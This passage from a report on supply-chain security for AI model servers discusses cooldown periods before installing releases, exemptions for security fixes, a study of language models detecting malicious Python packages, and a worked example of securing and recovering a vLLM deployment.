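The LMDeploy row is based on the assumption that the fixed version reached PyPI at the same time as the project's advisory, on April 18. A three-day wait before installing it would then have ended shortly before the attack, which Sysdig recorded on the morning of April 22. That would have been luck, because details of the vulnerability were already public and an attacker could have used them on the first day. A seven-day wait would have left the server vulnerable when the attack came.

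Waiting a week before installing a new release was safer than waiting three days in the torchtriton case, but even a three-day wait was risky for LMDeploy. No single waiting period suits both cases, so an operator needs to know what kind of release they are delaying.

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2021) gave US federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Two weeks is far too long for a public model server with a flaw like LMDeploy's, though it may be reasonable for a large agency with many systems.

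### A separate rule for security fixes

A workable rule is to hold routine releases for seven days but exempt fixes for published flaws. Those fixes still need some checks. The operator can look for an advisory outside the project's own page that names the fixed version, then install exactly that version with its hash. Before installing it, the operator should also compare its files with those of the previous release. In both LiteLLM attacks, an unexplained startup file would have been reason to stop.

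The operator should disable the exposed function as soon as any credible warning appears. An LMDeploy operator could have turned off image links on April 18 and upgraded once the checks were done. Disabling the function interrupts some service for a few days but does not require trusting new code.

Waiting for outside confirmation is a weak point. LMDeploy's advisory took almost three days to get from the project's repository to GitHub's main database. An operator who waited for the database entry before acting would have lost most of the available time.

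Attackers could also present a malicious release as an urgent fix. In March they controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and used it to close a genuine warning, so they could also have posted a false one. An outside advisory makes this harder but not impossible, because advisory databases often rely on information from maintainers.

Some security fixes aren't clearly labelled. Transformers 5.3.0 fixed a serious flaw 81 days before its CVE record appeared, so the release would have counted as a routine update under the rule. A team that installed routine updates after seven days would still have had the fix 74 days before the record. The rule fails here only for teams that let routine updates pile up. It also can't help when no fix exists, as with LMCache for up to nine days after the disclosure, when operators had to rely on isolation.

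PyPI shows how to set pip's waiting period to zero for one installation when installing an urgent fix, but the setting applies to every package the command installs. Unless a lock file pins the other packages, pip may also install dependencies that are only minutes old.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, rejects general waiting periods because people who wait rely on others to install a release and discover the problem. Paterson would instead have the package index hold each upload in a queue, where scanners could examine it and anyone could see what had changed. That would protect people who never change their settings. But the index would need an exception for urgent fixes, and attackers would try to use it.

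The LiteLLM cases partly support the free-rider argument. The first report in March came about because a user's laptop froze, so someone did have to be harmed before others learned of the attack. In October the report came from a security researcher, and researchers can examine a release while everyone else waits to install it.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for judging each release by what people know about it, not by its age. Sonatype sells tools for controlling open-source packages, so it has an interest in promoting this approach. The principle is sound, but anyone judging LiteLLM 1.107.0 by its signature and pipeline would have approved it. Waiting before installing new releases is crude, but it works even when nobody knows yet which fact to check.

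### Language models as malware detectors

If most users wait, somebody has to examine releases in the meantime, and language models are an obvious candidate. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 12 open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters.

The researchers assembled 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages. They tested detection with five ways of writing the prompt and up to three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Running every combination on all the packages would have cost too much, so they used one file from each of 103 packages, ten malicious and 93 harmless.

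They measured precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of malicious files that the model catches. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. A model that labelled all 103 files malicious would have an F1 score of about 0.18.

| Model | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
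| Qwen-3 Coder | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The models rarely missed malicious files, and recall fell below 0.5 in only 1.6% of the combinations. False alarms were the main problem, with precision below 0.5 in 51% of the combinations. Simply asking the question worked best on average, with an F1 of 0.74, while adding examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.23. Qwen-3 Coder's score went from 0 to 1 when only the temperature changed.

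False alarms are a bigger problem outside the test, where malicious packages are rarer. Suppose a model catches all ten malicious files and wrongly flags ten of the 93 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.5. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, the same model would raise about eight false alarms for each real detection. Malicious code is probably much rarer still among updates to established packages, which are what a model-server operator mostly installs.

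GPT-4.1's result is impressive but rests on ten malicious files, so a single miss would lower its recall by ten percentage points. The files were also short, with at most 260 lines in each harmless package and typically 36 in a malicious one, whereas the LiteLLM attackers hid their code in a large, genuine project. However, the study may underestimate current detectors, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models are much stronger.

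In a second test, the models had to choose from 47 types of suspicious behaviour for all 370 malicious packages. The average F1, weighted by how common each type was, fell to 0.48. The type closest to LiteLLM's malicious startup files was programs that install themselves to run at startup. The models found 28% of these cases, and only 4% of their warnings for this type were correct. These figures are rough because the type was rare in the data, but they give little reason to rely on a model's explanation.

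Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to choose packages for human review. The most useful input for an operator to give the model is probably the difference between two versions of a package, which is shorter than the whole package and shows what an attacker might have added. The comparison of file names should still run first, because it takes almost no computation.

### One deployment from start to finish

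Suppose an insurer wants a model to look at photos of damaged cars and answer questions from its claims staff. One machine with eight GPUs is enough, so the engineers install vLLM without Ray, LMCache or disaggregated serving. Leaving out each one removes code and at least one possible network port. LiteLLM's developers benefited from a similar choice in May 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly, so it did not use the package.

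The engineers choose a vLLM release that is more than seven days old and has no unfixed flaw affecting their setup. They download the model as safetensors at a fixed commit, read its settings file, remove any pickle files and leave `trust_remote_code` off. On a build machine without production credentials, they install the packages from the company mirror and create a lock file with hashes. They then build a container image, save its SBOM and deploy the image by its digest.

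The server accepts connections only from a proxy, which checks each employee's login and forwards only chat requests. Outgoing rules let the server connect only to the photo store and an internal DNS server. It doesn't need to contact Hugging Face because the model files are already on the machine. vLLM runs without administrator rights, and its only storage credential lets it read claim photos but not change them or open other folders.

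vLLM also stores compiled code and other data in cache folders, and loads them without checking for tampering. The engineers make these folders writable only by the vLLM process, since anyone else who could change them might be able to run code in the server.

Every two weeks the team updates the lock file with releases that have passed the seven-day wait. Someone on call receives security advisories for vLLM, PyTorch and the other main packages. If an advisory describes a flaw in image processing, that person can block photos at the proxy within minutes, keep text questions working and begin testing the fix.

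Suppose an image library contains planted code that nobody discovers for 12 days. The library gets through the waiting period and reaches the server. The firewall then blocks a connection from the vLLM container to an unfamiliar domain and alerts the team.

The engineers disconnect the machine and copy its disk for investigation. They don't run pip to repair it, because starting Python could start the malware again, as in October. Openwall likewise advised LiteLLM users to isolate affected systems and review them for unexpected changes. The blocked connection does not prove that the data never left, since the malware may have sent it by another route earlier.

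After the March attack, Datadog Security Labs recommended looking for signs of further access as well as the package. The team also revokes, from a clean computer, every credential the machine held: the storage credential, the proxy's key for calling vLLM, the private key for the server's web certificate and the login for the image registry. They revoke each old credential before using its replacement, to avoid the gap that Trivy's maintainers left.

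The saved SBOMs show that two other images contain the same library, so the engineers disconnect those servers too. They rebuild all three on fresh machines from the last lock file that predates the malicious release. They then check the photo store's access records, starting from the day they installed the library rather than the night of the alert. They tell the claims department which photos and questions an attacker could have read.

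Before reconnecting the servers, they try every old credential to make sure it no longer works. This test would have revealed that LiteLLM's master key still worked.
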